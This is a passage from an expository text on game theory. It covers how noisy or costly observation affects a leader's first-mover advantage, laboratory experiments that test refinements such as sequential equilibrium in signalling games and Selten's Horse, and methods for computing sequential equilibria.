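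In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium in this case, both players randomise. The leader plays S with probability 1/(1 + e), and after c the follower plays S with probability (1 − 2e)/(2 − 2e). When e is 0.1, the leader plays S about 91 per cent of the time and has an expected payoff of 4.62.

For small error rates, then, the possible outcomes are:

| The signal can be wrong after | S,S or close to it | C,C |
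|---|---|---|
| Neither move | Yes | No |
| Either move | Yes, with randomising | Yes |
| C only | Yes | Yes |
| S only | Yes, with randomising | No |

C,C remains an equilibrium outcome when an s can follow C, because the follower can then attribute an s to noise rather than to the leader having played S. S,S remains one without randomising when a c cannot follow S, because a follower who sees a c then knows that the leader did not play S. An analyst who adds noise to a model should therefore check which errors in the signal are possible. For example, an inspector who may miss a hidden drain but never reports one that isn't there makes errors in only one direction.

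It also matters whether the follower can tell when a signal is unreliable. A signal that is wrong 10 per cent of the time is equivalent to one that shows the true move with probability 0.8 and otherwise shows a random letter. If the follower can't tell a true signal from a random one, C,C is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Suppose instead that she sees the move with probability 0.8 and otherwise sees nothing. If she expects S, she plays S when she sees nothing and matches the move when she sees it. The leader then gets 4.8 from S and 0.8 × 3.2 + 0.2 × 6.4 = 3.84 from C, so S,S is an equilibrium. C,C is not, because a leader who deviated to S would get 0.8 × 4.8 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 4.16 instead of 3.2.

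With these payoffs, the prediction switches from C,C to S,S when the chance of being seen passes 1/2. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyse a similar game with different payoffs. In their game, the leader commits if the chance is at least 3/4, does not commit if it is at most 2/3, and randomises in between.

### Doubts about the leader

Under C,C, a follower whose signal is wrong only once in a million times still dismisses an s as an error. This is hard to believe, because the leader may instead have played S by mistake or for some private reason.

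Suppose the leader intends C but plays S by accident with probability t. Like the employer in Kim's example, the follower should believe a surprising signal if an accident is more likely than a wrong signal, which here means t > e. She then plays S after s. If the leader intends S and has accidents equally often, the follower should believe the signal c for the same reason. Since the follower matches both signals, the leader does best to aim for S as long as e is below 1/4. Apart from occasional accidents, the players reach S,S without deliberately randomising.

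If the probability t that the leader moves by mistake is smaller than the probability e that the signal is wrong, the follower dismisses the signal s as noise and (C,C) remains an equilibrium. (C,C) always survives under sequential and trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, however good the signal is, because both concepts let t go to zero while e stays fixed.

A leader's private information has a similar effect. In *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, Maggi (1999) studied a leader who knows something the follower doesn't, such as the leader's own costs. We can adapt this idea to Huck and Müller's payoffs by supposing that 2 per cent of leaders have costs that make S their best move whatever the follower does. The other 98 per cent have the usual payoffs, and the signal is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

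A few unusual leaders are enough to make all the others behave almost as if the follower could see their moves. If all the ordinary leaders played C, a follower who saw s would compare 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0198 for a true S with 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098 for a misreported C. S would be about twice as likely, so she would play S. An ordinary leader could then get about 4.77 by playing S, against 3.23 from C, so C,C is no longer an equilibrium. Ordinary leaders can't all play S either, because the follower would then ignore c. In the only equilibrium, leaders as a whole play S 99 per cent of the time, and the follower behaves as in van Damme and Hurkens' equilibrium.

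In Maggi's own model, as Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer describe it, small noise leaves every equilibrium outcome close to the one with perfect observation. The possible exception is a range of leaders who choose the same move despite their private differences, so the follower learns nothing from it.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer conclude that Bagwell's result is itself fragile, because nobody is completely certain how another person will behave. The objection is strong, but it depends on how much doubt the follower has. If only 0.5 per cent of leaders had a private reason to play S and the signal were wrong 1 per cent of the time, an s would still more likely be a misreported C, and C,C would survive. The leader's advantage is safe only when the follower's doubts are larger than the noise. That seems likely when the signal is very accurate, which is the case that made Bagwell's result so surprising.

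### Paying to look

Sometimes the follower can observe the leader's move exactly, but only at a cost. Felix Várdy showed in 2004 that any such cost, however small, has the same effect as noise on equilibria in which neither player randomises. In such an equilibrium, the follower already knows what the leader will do, so she has no reason to pay to look. The leader foresees this and plays C.

Here too, randomising restores the leader's whole advantage. Suppose that looking costs 0.08 marks and the leader plays S with probability 0.95. A follower who doesn't look plays S. If she looks, she can switch to C in the other 5 per cent of cases and gain 1.6 each time. Her average gain of 0.08 equals the cost of looking, so she is willing to look half the time. The leader then gets 4.8 from S. C gives the leader 3.2 if she looks and 6.4 if she doesn't, which also averages 4.8, so the leader is willing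 to randomise.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain the results on noise and on cost in the same way. They argue that the leader gains from commitment only if information about the leader's move is valuable to the follower, who will otherwise ignore it or not buy it. This fits the example with a cost, but not quite van Damme and Hurkens' equilibrium. There the follower is indifferent after c and could earn just as much by always playing S, so the signal is worth nothing to her. The leader still keeps nearly all the advantage because the follower happens to respond to the signal.

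The difference matters if she has to pay for a noisy signal. The leader must then play C often enough to make the signal worth buying. Suppose the signal costs k marks and is wrong with probability e. Before subtracting the price, it raises her expected payoff by 1.6 × (1 − e − x), where x is the probability that the leader plays S. This gain equals the price when x = 1 − e − k/1.6. With an error rate of 0.1 and a price of 0.08 marks, the leader plays S 85 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent when the signal is free.

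The randomised equilibria may disappear when the leader can choose any quantity or price in a range, as in many economic models. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, Morgan and Várdy (2013) showed that in many standard games, a small cost of observation gives both players the same equilibrium payoffs as if the follower could not observe the leader. Their examples include quantity competition and price competition between firms with different products.

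The duopoly from the previous section shows why. Each firm's profit is 3q − qr/2 − q²/2, where q is its own quantity and r its rival's. If firm 2 sees q, it answers with 3 − q/2. If it doesn't look, it produces some fixed quantity r₀. If it looks with probability p, firm 1's expected profit is quadratic in q, and the coefficient on q² is −(1/2 − p/4). This is negative for every p, so firm 1 has a single best quantity. It won't randomise, so firm 2 knows the quantity in advance and won't pay to see it. Both firms produce 2, as they would if firm 1's quantity were hidden.

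In the game with only S and C, the leader could be indifferent between two moves that lead to very different replies. If the leader can choose any quantity in a continuous range and the profit curve is like this one, a quantity between the two would be better than either.

Morgan and Várdy found that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational. In quantal-response equilibrium, for instance, players make better choices more often than worse ones but do not always choose the best. The follower then can't be sure what the leader has done, so she can gain by looking.

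In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse lets the follower choose how precisely to observe the leader's effort. Two players compete for a prize, and each is more likely to win by exerting more effort. The follower chooses a precision between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the signal shows the leader's true effort. Otherwise, the signal is random and independent of that effort. The follower must give up more payoff for higher precision, and perfect precision would require giving up too much.

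If the leader doesn't randomise, the follower buys no precision in observing the leader's effort, and the players exert the same efforts as in a simultaneous contest. Pelosse argues that there is also an equilibrium in which the leader randomises between two efforts and the follower pays for some precision, if its cost is low enough and the leader is the favourite to win. In this equilibrium the leader earns even more than if the follower could see the effort perfectly for free.

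This result depends heavily on how the model generates false signals. Pelosse draws them from the leader's own lottery over efforts when the leader randomises, but allows any distribution when the leader picks a definite effort. Choosing to randomise can therefore change what the follower sees as well as the effort itself. In an ordinary game, a lottery played against a fixed opponent gives the average payoff of the moves it contains, so it cannot beat all of them. Pelosse's equilibrium seems to require a leader who can hand the choice to a randomising device and a signal that responds to this decision. Where neither is plausible, Morgan and Várdy's conclusion looks safer.

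### Huck and Müller's experiment

Huck and Müller ran their experiment at Humboldt University in Berlin in early 1998. They assigned 120 economics students to three versions of the game, with error rates of 0, 1 and 10 per cent. Each version had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. Another 22 students later played the 10 per cent version for ten rounds.

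In the noisy versions, each leader wrote a move on a sticker, put it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The experimenters wrote a signal on the outside, and the chip determined whether it matched the leader's move. The follower wrote a reply on the sealed envelope. Once all the followers had replied, they could open their envelopes and see the leader's actual move.

| Error rate | Leaders who played S in each round | Ended in S,S | Ended in C,C |
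|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15, 17, 17, 14, 14 of 20 | 69% | 22% |
| 1% | 13, 16, 18, 17, 19 of 20 | 74% | 13% |
| 10%, five rounds | 7, 10, 9, 11, 14 of 20 | 47% | 40% |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3, 10, 6, 7, 9, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 of 11 | 61% | 24% |

At 10 per cent noise, most leaders played C in the first round, which gives Bagwell's prediction some support. But leaders moved towards S with experience. By the fifth round, play looked like play without noise, and in the longer session it settled near S,S. At 1 per cent noise, S,S was slightly more common than with perfect observation. Huck and Müller report that some students with perfect observation seem to have grown bored and tried C.

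The followers' behaviour explains the pattern. In C,C, a follower should play C after every signal, but in the noisy versions fewer than 8 per cent of followers who saw s played C. Leaders learned that followers would usually reply to a signal of s with S, and they took advantage of this.

Huck and Müller concluded that experienced players may have reached van Damme and Hurkens' equilibrium. The leaders' choices in the final rounds are compatible with it, but the followers' replies to c fit it less well. At 10 per cent noise, the equilibrium probability that a follower plays S after c is 0.375; across both sessions, followers did so 10 times out of 84. At 1 per cent noise, the probability is 0.49, and followers played S 4 times out of 18. These totals include early rounds, when many leaders really were playing C, and the final rounds contain too few c signals for a useful test.

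A simpler explanation is that followers treated the signal as accurate. If the leader always plays S, a follower who matches every signal loses little. The loss is 1.6 marks when the signal is wrong, which averages 0.16 marks per round at 10 per cent noise and 0.016 at 1 per cent. The leader's best move against such a follower is S, which has an expected payoff of 4.48 at 10 per cent noise, compared with 3.52 from C. This would produce the same high rate of S,S even if no one calculated the right probabilities.

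The experiment is small. Each row of the table comes from one session, and the students in a session kept learning from one another, so their choices are not independent. In the final three rounds of the longer session, every choice of C came from the same two leaders, who said afterwards that they found C less risky. Because only two moves were available, the experiment also can't show whether noise would push leaders towards an intermediate quantity, which Huck and Müller thought possible in a richer market.

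The published version of *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000) reports four versions of the game instead of three, and again finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players. *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining* (2006), by Müller and three co-authors including Fischer and Güth, qualifies this finding. It summarises the published experiment as showing that followers ignore low noise but that play converges to C,C when the noise is high. The 1998 paper found no such convergence at an error rate of 10 per cent, so the change presumably appeared with a noisier signal. That would not be surprising, because above an error rate of 25 per cent C is the leader's best move even against a follower who believes every signal.

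Müller found in *The quality of the signal matters* that leaders played S because of the signal's quality, not because they knew they were moving first. Hammond uses knowledge of who moves first to explain play in Battle of the Sexes, but that theory doesn't predict S here, because S,S is not an equilibrium when the follower sees nothing.

Experiments with other kinds of imperfect observation had similar results. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that when Morgan and Várdy charged followers to see the leader's move, leaders kept their advantage if the cost was low and lost it if the cost was high. Fischer and colleagues studied bargaining over 100 points. The first player made a demand, and the second player either saw it and could accept or reject it, or didn't see it and had to make a demand too. In the second case, both players got nothing if their demands added up to more than 100.

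The first player knew only the probability that the second would see the demand. When this probability was 0.1, first players asked for 50.3 points on average, and when it was 0.9 they asked for 58.6. The theory Fischer and colleagues tested predicted a much larger increase, from 52.6 to 90.9. First players were cautious in using the advantage of having their demand seen, and they had some reason to be. At a probability of 0.9, second players who saw the demand rejected it 22 per cent of the time, although rejecting it left them with nothing.

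## Do people play as the refinements predict?

In the experiments on noisy observation, every Nash equilibrium was both subgame perfect and sequential, so the results could not show which refinement predicts play better. Comparing the two requires a game with a Nash equilibrium that is subgame perfect but not sequential. Experimenters have mostly used signalling games for this.

In a signalling game, chance gives player 1, the sender, a type that only the sender sees. The sender chooses a message, and player 2, the receiver, acts after seeing the message but not the type. As with the wrapped books, the whole game is the only subgame, so subgame perfection allows every Nash equilibrium. Sequential equilibrium also requires the receiver's reply to each unused message to be optimal under some belief about the type. Any such belief is consistent, because the two types can send an unused message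 by mistake at different rates.

A receiver who gets an unexpected message is in much the same position as player 2 after an unexpected entry. A reply that is worse for her than another, whatever the sender's type, is like Fight in the hidden entry game, and people should avoid it for the same reason.

Findings about beliefs in signaling games carry over less well to games with hidden actions. After an unexpected message, the receiver can fall back on the known odds of each type, but player 2 has no such odds for A and B. She can also dismiss B as a foolish choice, while the receiver can't dismiss a type on those grounds because nobody chooses it.

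### An empty threat in the laboratory

Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990), in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, tested eight such games in a working paper that became a journal article in 1994. Only their Game 3 separates sequential equilibrium from subgame perfection. Its two types are equally likely, and the payoffs are as follows, with the sender's first:

| Message and type | a1 | a2 | a3 |
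|---|---|---|---|
| m1, type 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| m1, type 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 3, 2 |
| m2, type 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| m2, type 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 4 | 3, 1 |
| m3, type 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| m3, type 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

In one equilibrium, both types send m1 and the receiver plans to play a2 after every message. After m1, a2 gives the receiver 3 on average, compared with 2 from a1 and 2.5 from a3. The sender gets 2 as type 1 and 1 as type 2, and cannot do better with another message, since m3 would give 0. But after m3, a2 also gives the receiver 0, while a1 gives at least 1 whatever the sender's type. Since a2 is not a best response to any belief after m3, the equilibrium is not sequential.

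In the sequential equilibrium, both types send m3 and the receiver plays a1. The sender gets 3 as type 1 and 2 as type 2, and the receiver gets 1.5 on average. As in the entry games, player 2 would be better off if player 1 believed the empty threat.

Banks and his co-authors ran 13 sessions with students from three American universities and technical staff from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In each period, a computer network divided six people into random, anonymous pairs, so that each play would resemble a single encounter. The group played each game for ten periods before starting the next. At the end of each period, both players learned the type, the message, the action and the payoffs. Each payoff point was worth 25 cents, and people earned about $20 on average for two hours.

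In Game 3, the sequential outcome occurred 63 per cent of the time in the first five periods and 73 per cent in the last five. The other equilibrium outcome also rose, from 12 to 22 per cent, as play that fitted neither equilibrium became rarer.

In the last five periods, senders chose m3 47 times, and no receiver carried out the threat to answer with a2. The less refined outcome persisted because some senders kept choosing m1. In a session that continued for 20 periods, the sequential outcome reached 97 per cent in the last ten.

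This is good evidence that people don't carry out a threat that is bad for them under every belief. It is weaker evidence that senders reason as sequential equilibrium assumes, because the sequential equilibrium also gives both types of sender a higher payoff. A sender could try m3 simply in the hope of getting 3 or 2.

### What happened in the games with stricter tests

In Games 4 to 8, both equilibria are sequential, but one also satisfies a stricter rule about beliefs. For example, Game 4 tests the intuitive criterion of In-Koo Cho and David Kreps, under which the receiver should not believe that an unexpected message came from a type that could only lose by sending it. The shares below are for the first and last five periods, and the second column compares the sender's payoffs in the two equilibria.

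| Game | Types that earn more in the more refined equilibrium | More refined outcome | Less refined outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Both | 63%, then 73% | 12%, then 22% |
| 4 | Type 2 | 53%, then 68% | 13%, then 3% |
| 5 | Type 2 | 37%, then 43% | 22%, then 10% |
| 6 | Neither | 28%, then 37% | 32%, then 32% |
| 7 | Type 2 | 30%, then 20% | 35%, then 43% |
| 8 | Both | 59%, then 56% | 13%, then 6% |

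The more refined outcome usually became more common as players gained experience, but in Game 7 the less refined outcome was already more common and its lead grew. The less refined equilibrium in that game gives both types of sender a payoff of 3, while the more refined one gives a payoff of only 1 to type 1 and 4 to type 2. Most type 1 senders chose the message that could bring them 3.

Game 8 was an anomaly in the other direction. It separates Kohlberg and Mertens' strategic stability from a slightly weaker rule, and the argument for the stable equilibrium is the most complicated of all. Yet people clearly preferred that equilibrium. They probably had not worked through every pattern of small mistakes. A simpler explanation is that both types of sender get 3 in the stable equilibrium and 2 in the other.

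Banks and colleagues found that senders tended to choose the message from the equilibrium with the higher payoff for their own type, even though each equilibrium in these games requires both types to send the same message. In Game 4, 90 per cent of type 2 senders chose the more refined message in the later periods, but only half of type 1 senders did. In Game 6, however, 71 per cent of type 2 senders chose the more refined message, although its equilibrium would give them a payoff of 2 instead of 3.

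Because the rules are nested, the more refined equilibrium in each of these games is also the stable one. People reached it about two-thirds of the time in Games 3 and 4, but only about a third of the time in Games 5 to 7. We therefore can't conclude from the table that people follow refinements up to some level of difficulty and then stop. Banks and colleagues concluded that no refinement predicted well in every game.

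### Payoffs that change what people learn

In *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, Brandts and Holt (1993) varied the payoffs of signalling games without changing which equilibria existed or which refinements they passed. One kind of game had two Nash equilibria, only one of them sequential. The other had two sequential equilibria, only one of which passed a test like the intuitive criterion. In both kinds, subjects played the more refined equilibrium more often under some payoffs and the less refined one more often under others.

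A change to the hidden entry game shows how this might happen. Suppose a fight gives player 1 −10 instead of −1. Out with Fight is still a Nash equilibrium that isn't sequential, and A with Yield is still the only sequential equilibrium. Now suppose player 1 is inexperienced and thinks Fight and Yield are equally likely. With the original payoffs, A gives an expected payoff of 0.5, so player 1 enters and discovers that player 2 yields. With the new payoffs, A gives −4, so player 1 stays out and never finds out what player 2 would have done.

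Both refinements describe a state in which players already know each other's strategies, so they don't explain how players get there. Brandts and Holt conjectured that the way players form beliefs could lead them to a less refined equilibrium. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games* compared this idea with Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho's broader learning model. Brandts and Holt's idea captured the direction in which players switched strategies but not the speed, which the broader model predicted better.

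Results that favor the less refined equilibrium are a more serious problem for sequential equilibrium than the anomaly in Game 7, because both equilibria in Game 7 were sequential. Brandts and Holt's first kind of game tests the same distinction as Game 3, so Game 3's result may depend partly on its payoffs. A dominated threat can persist if player 1 is too cautious to test it.

How researchers score the data also matters. Harless and Camerer (1995), in *An error rate analysis of experimental data testing Nash refinements*, objected to judging a refinement only by the share of outcomes that match it exactly. In Game 3, for example, m3 followed by a3 matches neither equilibrium, so a simple count treats it like any other failure, even though the sender chose the sequential message. Harless and Camerer instead used the whole distribution of outcomes and a scale of how far each one was from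 the prediction. This reversed earlier conclusions about how accurate the refinements were.

Their method could make a large difference in Game 5, where 47 per cent of later outcomes matched neither equilibrium, but a smaller one in Game 3, where only 5 per cent did. The receivers' refusal to play a2 after m3 doesn't depend on the scoring method.

### A hidden action with three players

Selten's Horse, a game from Selten's 1975 paper, separates the two refinements through a hidden action instead of a hidden type, although it needs three players. Player 1 chooses D or C. After C, player 2 chooses c, which ends the game, or d. After either D or C and d, player 3 chooses L or R without knowing which happened. In the version that Sadanand and Tsakas (2023), in *Selten's Horse*, tested, the payoffs to the three players in order are:

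| Moves before player 3 | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| D | 3, 3, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| C, then d | 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| C, then c | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

In one Nash equilibrium, player 1 chooses D, player 3 chooses L, and player 2 plans c. It is subgame perfect because the game has no smaller subgame. But it isn't sequential, because if player 2 had to move while expecting L, player 2 would get 4 from d and only 1 from c. In the sequential outcome, player 1 chooses C, player 2 chooses c, and player 3 plans R, so everyone gets 1.

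Sadanand and Tsakas found that people strongly avoided the sequential outcome. The most common result was D followed by L. They report that a 2022 experiment by Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten, with a very different design, produced this result even more often.

The Horse therefore gives the opposite evidence from Game 3, but the rejected equilibria also fail for different reasons. In Game 3, the receiver's bad plan keeps the sender from a better outcome. In the Horse, D with L gives everyone more than the sequential outcome, and player 2's planned mistake doesn't threaten anyone. Sadanand and Tsakas argue that requiring player 2 to plan well here is excessive. Still, the plan matters to the equilibrium, because if player 1 expected player 2 to choose d and player 3 to choose L, player 1 would switch to C to get 4.

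A preference for outcomes that pay the first mover well could explain the results of both experiments. However, when Sadanand and Tsakas had player 3 move first, still unseen by the other two, some people in that role chose L, aiming for the outcome worth 2 to them. The other two players exploited this by playing C and d, which gave them 4 each and player 3 nothing.

### Turning down an outside option

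Both refinements allow player 1 to take the sure payoff of 2 in the outside-option game. Experiments with such games instead test forward induction, which predicts entry followed by T and L.

In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) found that adding an outside option changed play, but that forward induction explained little of the change. To separate forward induction from other explanations, we can offer player 1 an option worth less than they would get in any equilibrium after entry. Player 2 then learns nothing about player 1's next move when player 1 turns the option down. As Sadanand and Tsakas describe the group's experiments, people mostly played player 1's preferred equilibrium whether the option was valuable, worthless or absent. Cooper and colleagues suggest that merely offering the option to one player made that player's preferred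 equilibrium stand out.

This result makes it hard to treat entry followed by T and L as proof of forward induction. In a later experiment by the same group, according to the review in *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (Blume, Kriss and Weber, 2016), having the option helped player 1, but players often took it when forward induction implied they should not. The paper also reports that Huck and Müller tested a related game in which one player could throw money away before a hidden move. Their results supported forward induction when people saw the game as a tree, but not when they saw the equivalent table.

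*An Experiment on Forward vs. Backward Induction* found that Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection fitted its data much better than forward induction did. Fairness could also explain why people took the outside option. If player 1 expects player 2 to care about how equally the payoffs are divided, entering may be less attractive than it would be based on money alone. Learning from naive starting beliefs could also explain these results, but not the results of closely related experiments.

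Blume and colleagues' own experiment was more favourable. Two players choose at the same time between a risky action, which earns the most if both choose it, and a safer one. Without communication, people tend to settle on the safer action, but here each player could first pay to send a message. Suppose both players expect silence followed by the safer action. A player who pays for a message anyway must expect to earn more than that equilibrium gives, and so must plan to take the risky action. If the other player understands this, they will take the risky action too, so the message is worth sending and the equilibrium fails.

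When messages were moderately priced, people rarely sent them, yet from the start, the most common behaviour was for both players to stay silent and choose the risky action. When a message cost more than anyone could gain by sending it, people also stayed silent, but they mostly ended up choosing the safer action. This suggests that the option to send a useful message affected play even when nobody used it. If the option had merely made the better equilibrium stand out, it should have had the same effect at the high price.

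### Knowing who moved first

A player may also respond to the order of hidden moves. Rapoport (1997), in *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form*, conjectured that in Battle of the Sexes, knowing who moved first would help players coordinate on the first mover's preferred outcome. But he didn't test the two-player game, because he thought critics might find the effect too transparent or doubt that it would extend to larger groups.

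In one of his experiments, 45 students at the University of Haifa played in groups of five. Each asked for some amount from a common pool without seeing the others' requests. If the total was no more than the pool held, everyone received what they had asked for; otherwise, nobody received anything. The students knew their position in the order and the possible sizes of the pool. Their average requests were:

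| Size of pool | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 500 | 95 | 92 | 88 | 81 | 85 |
| 250 to 750 | 139 | 110 | 106 | 113 | 102 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 182 | 164 | 154 | 117 | 121 |

Across all three conditions, the average request fell from 139 in the first position to 102 in the fifth. The effect of position was statistically significant when the pool's size was uncertain, but not when it was exactly 500. In an earlier study where players could see previous requests, the average fell from 172 to 102. Players whose requests were hidden therefore behaved partly as if later players could see those requests. They also expected players in earlier positions to ask for more.

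Neither refinement explains this pattern, because changing the order of the hidden requests doesn't change which equilibria the refinements allow. The game has many equilibria, though, so the order could help players choose among them, as Hammond argued for two players. Sadanand and Tsakas report that Müller and Asha Sadanand found similar behaviour in 2003, particularly in simple games.

### Asking about moves that nobody makes

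In all these experiments, it is hard to observe how people behave at a point that play should never reach. If people follow the equilibrium, there is nothing to observe, and if they often depart from it, the point is no longer unexpected. In Game 3, receivers faced m3 so often that their replies couldn't show what they would have believed if it had been a surprise. This doesn't matter for a2, which is bad under every belief. But it matters in the belief-dependent entry game, where player 2 might reasonably play L when entry is common and R when it is rare.

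*Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games* (Siniscalchi 2022) proposed a way to learn about such beliefs. If player 1 stays out in the outside-option game, the experimenter can't ask player 2 to bet on T or B after entry. The experimenter also can't calculate the belief from player 2's initial expectations if player 2 gives entry a probability of zero. Player 1 has no reason to bet carefully on player 2's reply, since choosing Out means the bet is never settled. Forcing player 1 to enter would change the game, because player 2 could no longer infer anything from the decision to enter.

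Siniscalchi's method works as follows:

1. Each player privately reports a complete plan and may choose between a bet on the other's plan and a fixed prize that the experimenter pays only if that plan allows play to reach the point in question.
2. The experimenter picks one player at random. That player plays the original game, while the experimenter carries out the other player's reported plan.
3. The selected player receives, with equal probability, the payoff from playing, the payoff from the bet, or a small bonus for having acted in line with the reported plan. The other player receives a fixed amount.

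The reported plan isn't binding, but the bonus gives the player a reason to report it honestly. Player 1 can bet on player 2's reply to entry even while choosing Out, because player 2's report settles the bet. Player 2 can bet on T after entry. If player 2 prefers a bet that pays 1 if T is played to a fixed prize of 0.5, player 2 believes that T has a probability of at least 0.5 after entry. The experimenter can measure this belief more precisely by varying the prize.

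But if player 2 is certain that player 1 will stay out, player 2 expects to earn nothing from either the bet or the prize. Sequential rationality then allows either choice, so the choice needn't reveal player 2's belief. Siniscalchi therefore assumes structural rationality, which requires a plan to be optimal under some tiny change in beliefs that gives positive probability to every information set where the player moves. He proves that, under this assumption, the bets reveal beliefs without changing which plans are optimal in the original game.

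The assumption is plausible, since most people would prefer a bet that might pay more after a surprise. But it is stronger than sequential rationality on this point, so an experiment that uses the method can't test sequential rationality separately from the assumption. If the answers look wrong, the players may have unusual beliefs or may not care about a bet they expect never to matter.

Asking for plans may also change what people do. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, cite a survey of 29 comparisons between asking people for plans in advance and letting them play move by move. The survey found no difference in 16 comparisons, a difference in four and mixed evidence in nine.

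In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, the same people played six centipede games in three ways: move by move, by choosing a complete plan, and by choosing from a reduced list that merged plans with the same result. People stopped later with the reduced list. To explain this in part, Hu and colleagues suppose that some players choose at random and that others anticipate it. When playing move by move, a random player with three chances to stop does so at the first chance half the time. The same is true when the player chooses among the eight complete plans, because four of them stop at the first chance. Only one of the four plans on the reduced list does, so a random choice from that list stops there a quarter of the time. Hu and colleagues found no significant difference between complete plans and move-by-move play in five of the six games.

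This is encouraging for Siniscalchi's method, which asks for complete plans. It is also evidence against using the reduced normal form to predict behaviour, since people acted differently in versions of a game with the same reduced normal form.

### How people interpret a mistake

In *Off-Path Beliefs*, Gonçalves, Kneeland and Ziegler (2026) tested more directly whether people treat an unexpected move as an isolated slip. Their participants chose one of two boxes, each containing two sums of money, and then chose one of the sums in that box. They could make a clear mistake at either step, by choosing the box without the largest sum or by taking the smaller sum from the box they chose. Other people then predicted these choices and earned money for accuracy. The task involved no opponent, so fairness or strategic motives can't explain a bad choice.

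People chose the wrong box 5.73 per cent of the time. When they only had to choose between two sums, they took the smaller one 2.37 per cent of the time. After choosing the wrong box, they were over ten percentage points more likely to take the smaller sum. Some people made more mistakes than others, so choosing the wrong box was evidence that a person was prone to mistakes.

This connection between mistakes conflicts with sequential equilibrium's assumption that slips are independent, and fits Merotto and Wolitzky's suggestion that mistakes may have a common cause. The people making predictions noticed the connection but greatly underestimated it, using only about a ninth of the information in the first mistake. More than one in eight of them had always given the wrong box a probability of zero. When asked what would happen after someone chose it, they expected no more mistakes than after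 the right choice, much as consistency requires.

The task resembles the two-move version of the belief-dependent entry game. If player 1's mistakes there followed the pattern in this experiment, an unexpected entry would make B more likely. B would probably still be far less likely than A, so player 2 should play L.

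## How are these equilibria computed, and what changes with a continuum of actions?

The games in the earlier sections were small enough to solve by hand, but larger trees need an algorithm. Subgame perfection helps because the algorithm can use backward induction to solve one subgame at a time. If we want only one equilibrium, the total work is the sum of the work on each subgame. Finding all of them requires checking every combination of subgame equilibria, and ten separate subgames with three equilibria each, like the one in the outside-option game, have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations.

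Sequential equilibrium can't be split up this way. We find optimal moves by working back from the end of the tree and beliefs by working forward from the start. Each depends on the other, so an algorithm has to solve for both together. At unreached information sets, it also has to handle a limit as the probability of mistakes goes to zero.

### Methods for two players

The most direct way to find Nash equilibria is to list every complete plan and search the resulting table, but the list grows exponentially. Suppose player 1 lays any of 52 cards face up and player 2 answers yes or no. Player 2 then has 2⁵² plans, or about 4.5 quadrillion. Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel developed a shorter description, the sequence form, which assigns a probability to each sequence of a player's own moves. In this example, player 2 has only 104 such sequences, two for each card.

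The sequence form works especially well with two players. The probability of an ending is the product of one number for each player and any chance probabilities. With one player's numbers fixed, expected payoffs are linear in the other's, so an algorithm can search for an equilibrium by solving linear equations. With three players, the unknown numbers of two opponents are multiplied together, so the equations are no longer linear. Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Characterization of Nash Equilibrium in Behavioral Strategies through Local Sequential Rationality*, trace the two-player methods to Robert Wilson, who adapted an older algorithm for games written as payoff tables to game trees.

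But the sequence form omits some of the information needed to refine equilibria. In the Stop or Go game, if player 2 plans to stop, then "Go, then L" and "Go, then R" both have probability zero, so the sequence form doesn't record which she would choose after Go. In 2006 Peter Bro Miltersen and Troels Bjerre Sørensen published a method for computing sequential equilibria of two-player games by finding a quasi-perfect equilibrium, which is always sequential. Cao and Dang warn that computing a stricter kind of equilibrium than sequential equilibrium can take more computation.

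### Writing the definition as equations

Graf, Engesser and Nebel (2024), in *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria*, describe a program that finds every sequential equilibrium of a small game with any number of players. The program treats the probability of each move and the belief that play has reached each point as unknowns, and turns the definition of sequential equilibrium into polynomial equations and inequalities.

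Sequential rationality gives two conditions for each move. Let p be the planned probability of the move, V its expected payoff and U the expected payoff of the whole plan at that information set. Then

V − U ≤ 0 and p × (V − U) = 0.

No move can do better than the plan, and any move the player uses must do equally well. These local conditions are enough only if beliefs are consistent. In an example from Graf and colleagues with inconsistent beliefs, changing a later move would lose a player 2 when judged at the point where she makes it, but would raise her expected payoff from 1 to 2 when judged from her earlier information set.

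Consistency is harder to write down. In the belief-dependent entry game, let a and b be the probabilities of A and B, and let m be player 2's belief in A. The condition is

m × b = (1 − m) × a.

If player 1 enters with positive probability, this equation is Bayes' rule. If a and b are both zero, every m satisfies it, which is why player 2 could hold any belief in the one-move tree. In the two-move tree, a and b are the probabilities after In, so they add up to 1 and the equation becomes m = a, as we found earlier.

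We would miss this if we applied Bayes' rule carelessly. If i is the probability of In, we could write m × i × b = (1 − m) × i × a, but that equation holds for every m when i is zero. The program therefore has to find the equations that remain after the probabilities of shared mistakes cancel. In bigger trees, these equations can also link beliefs at different information sets.

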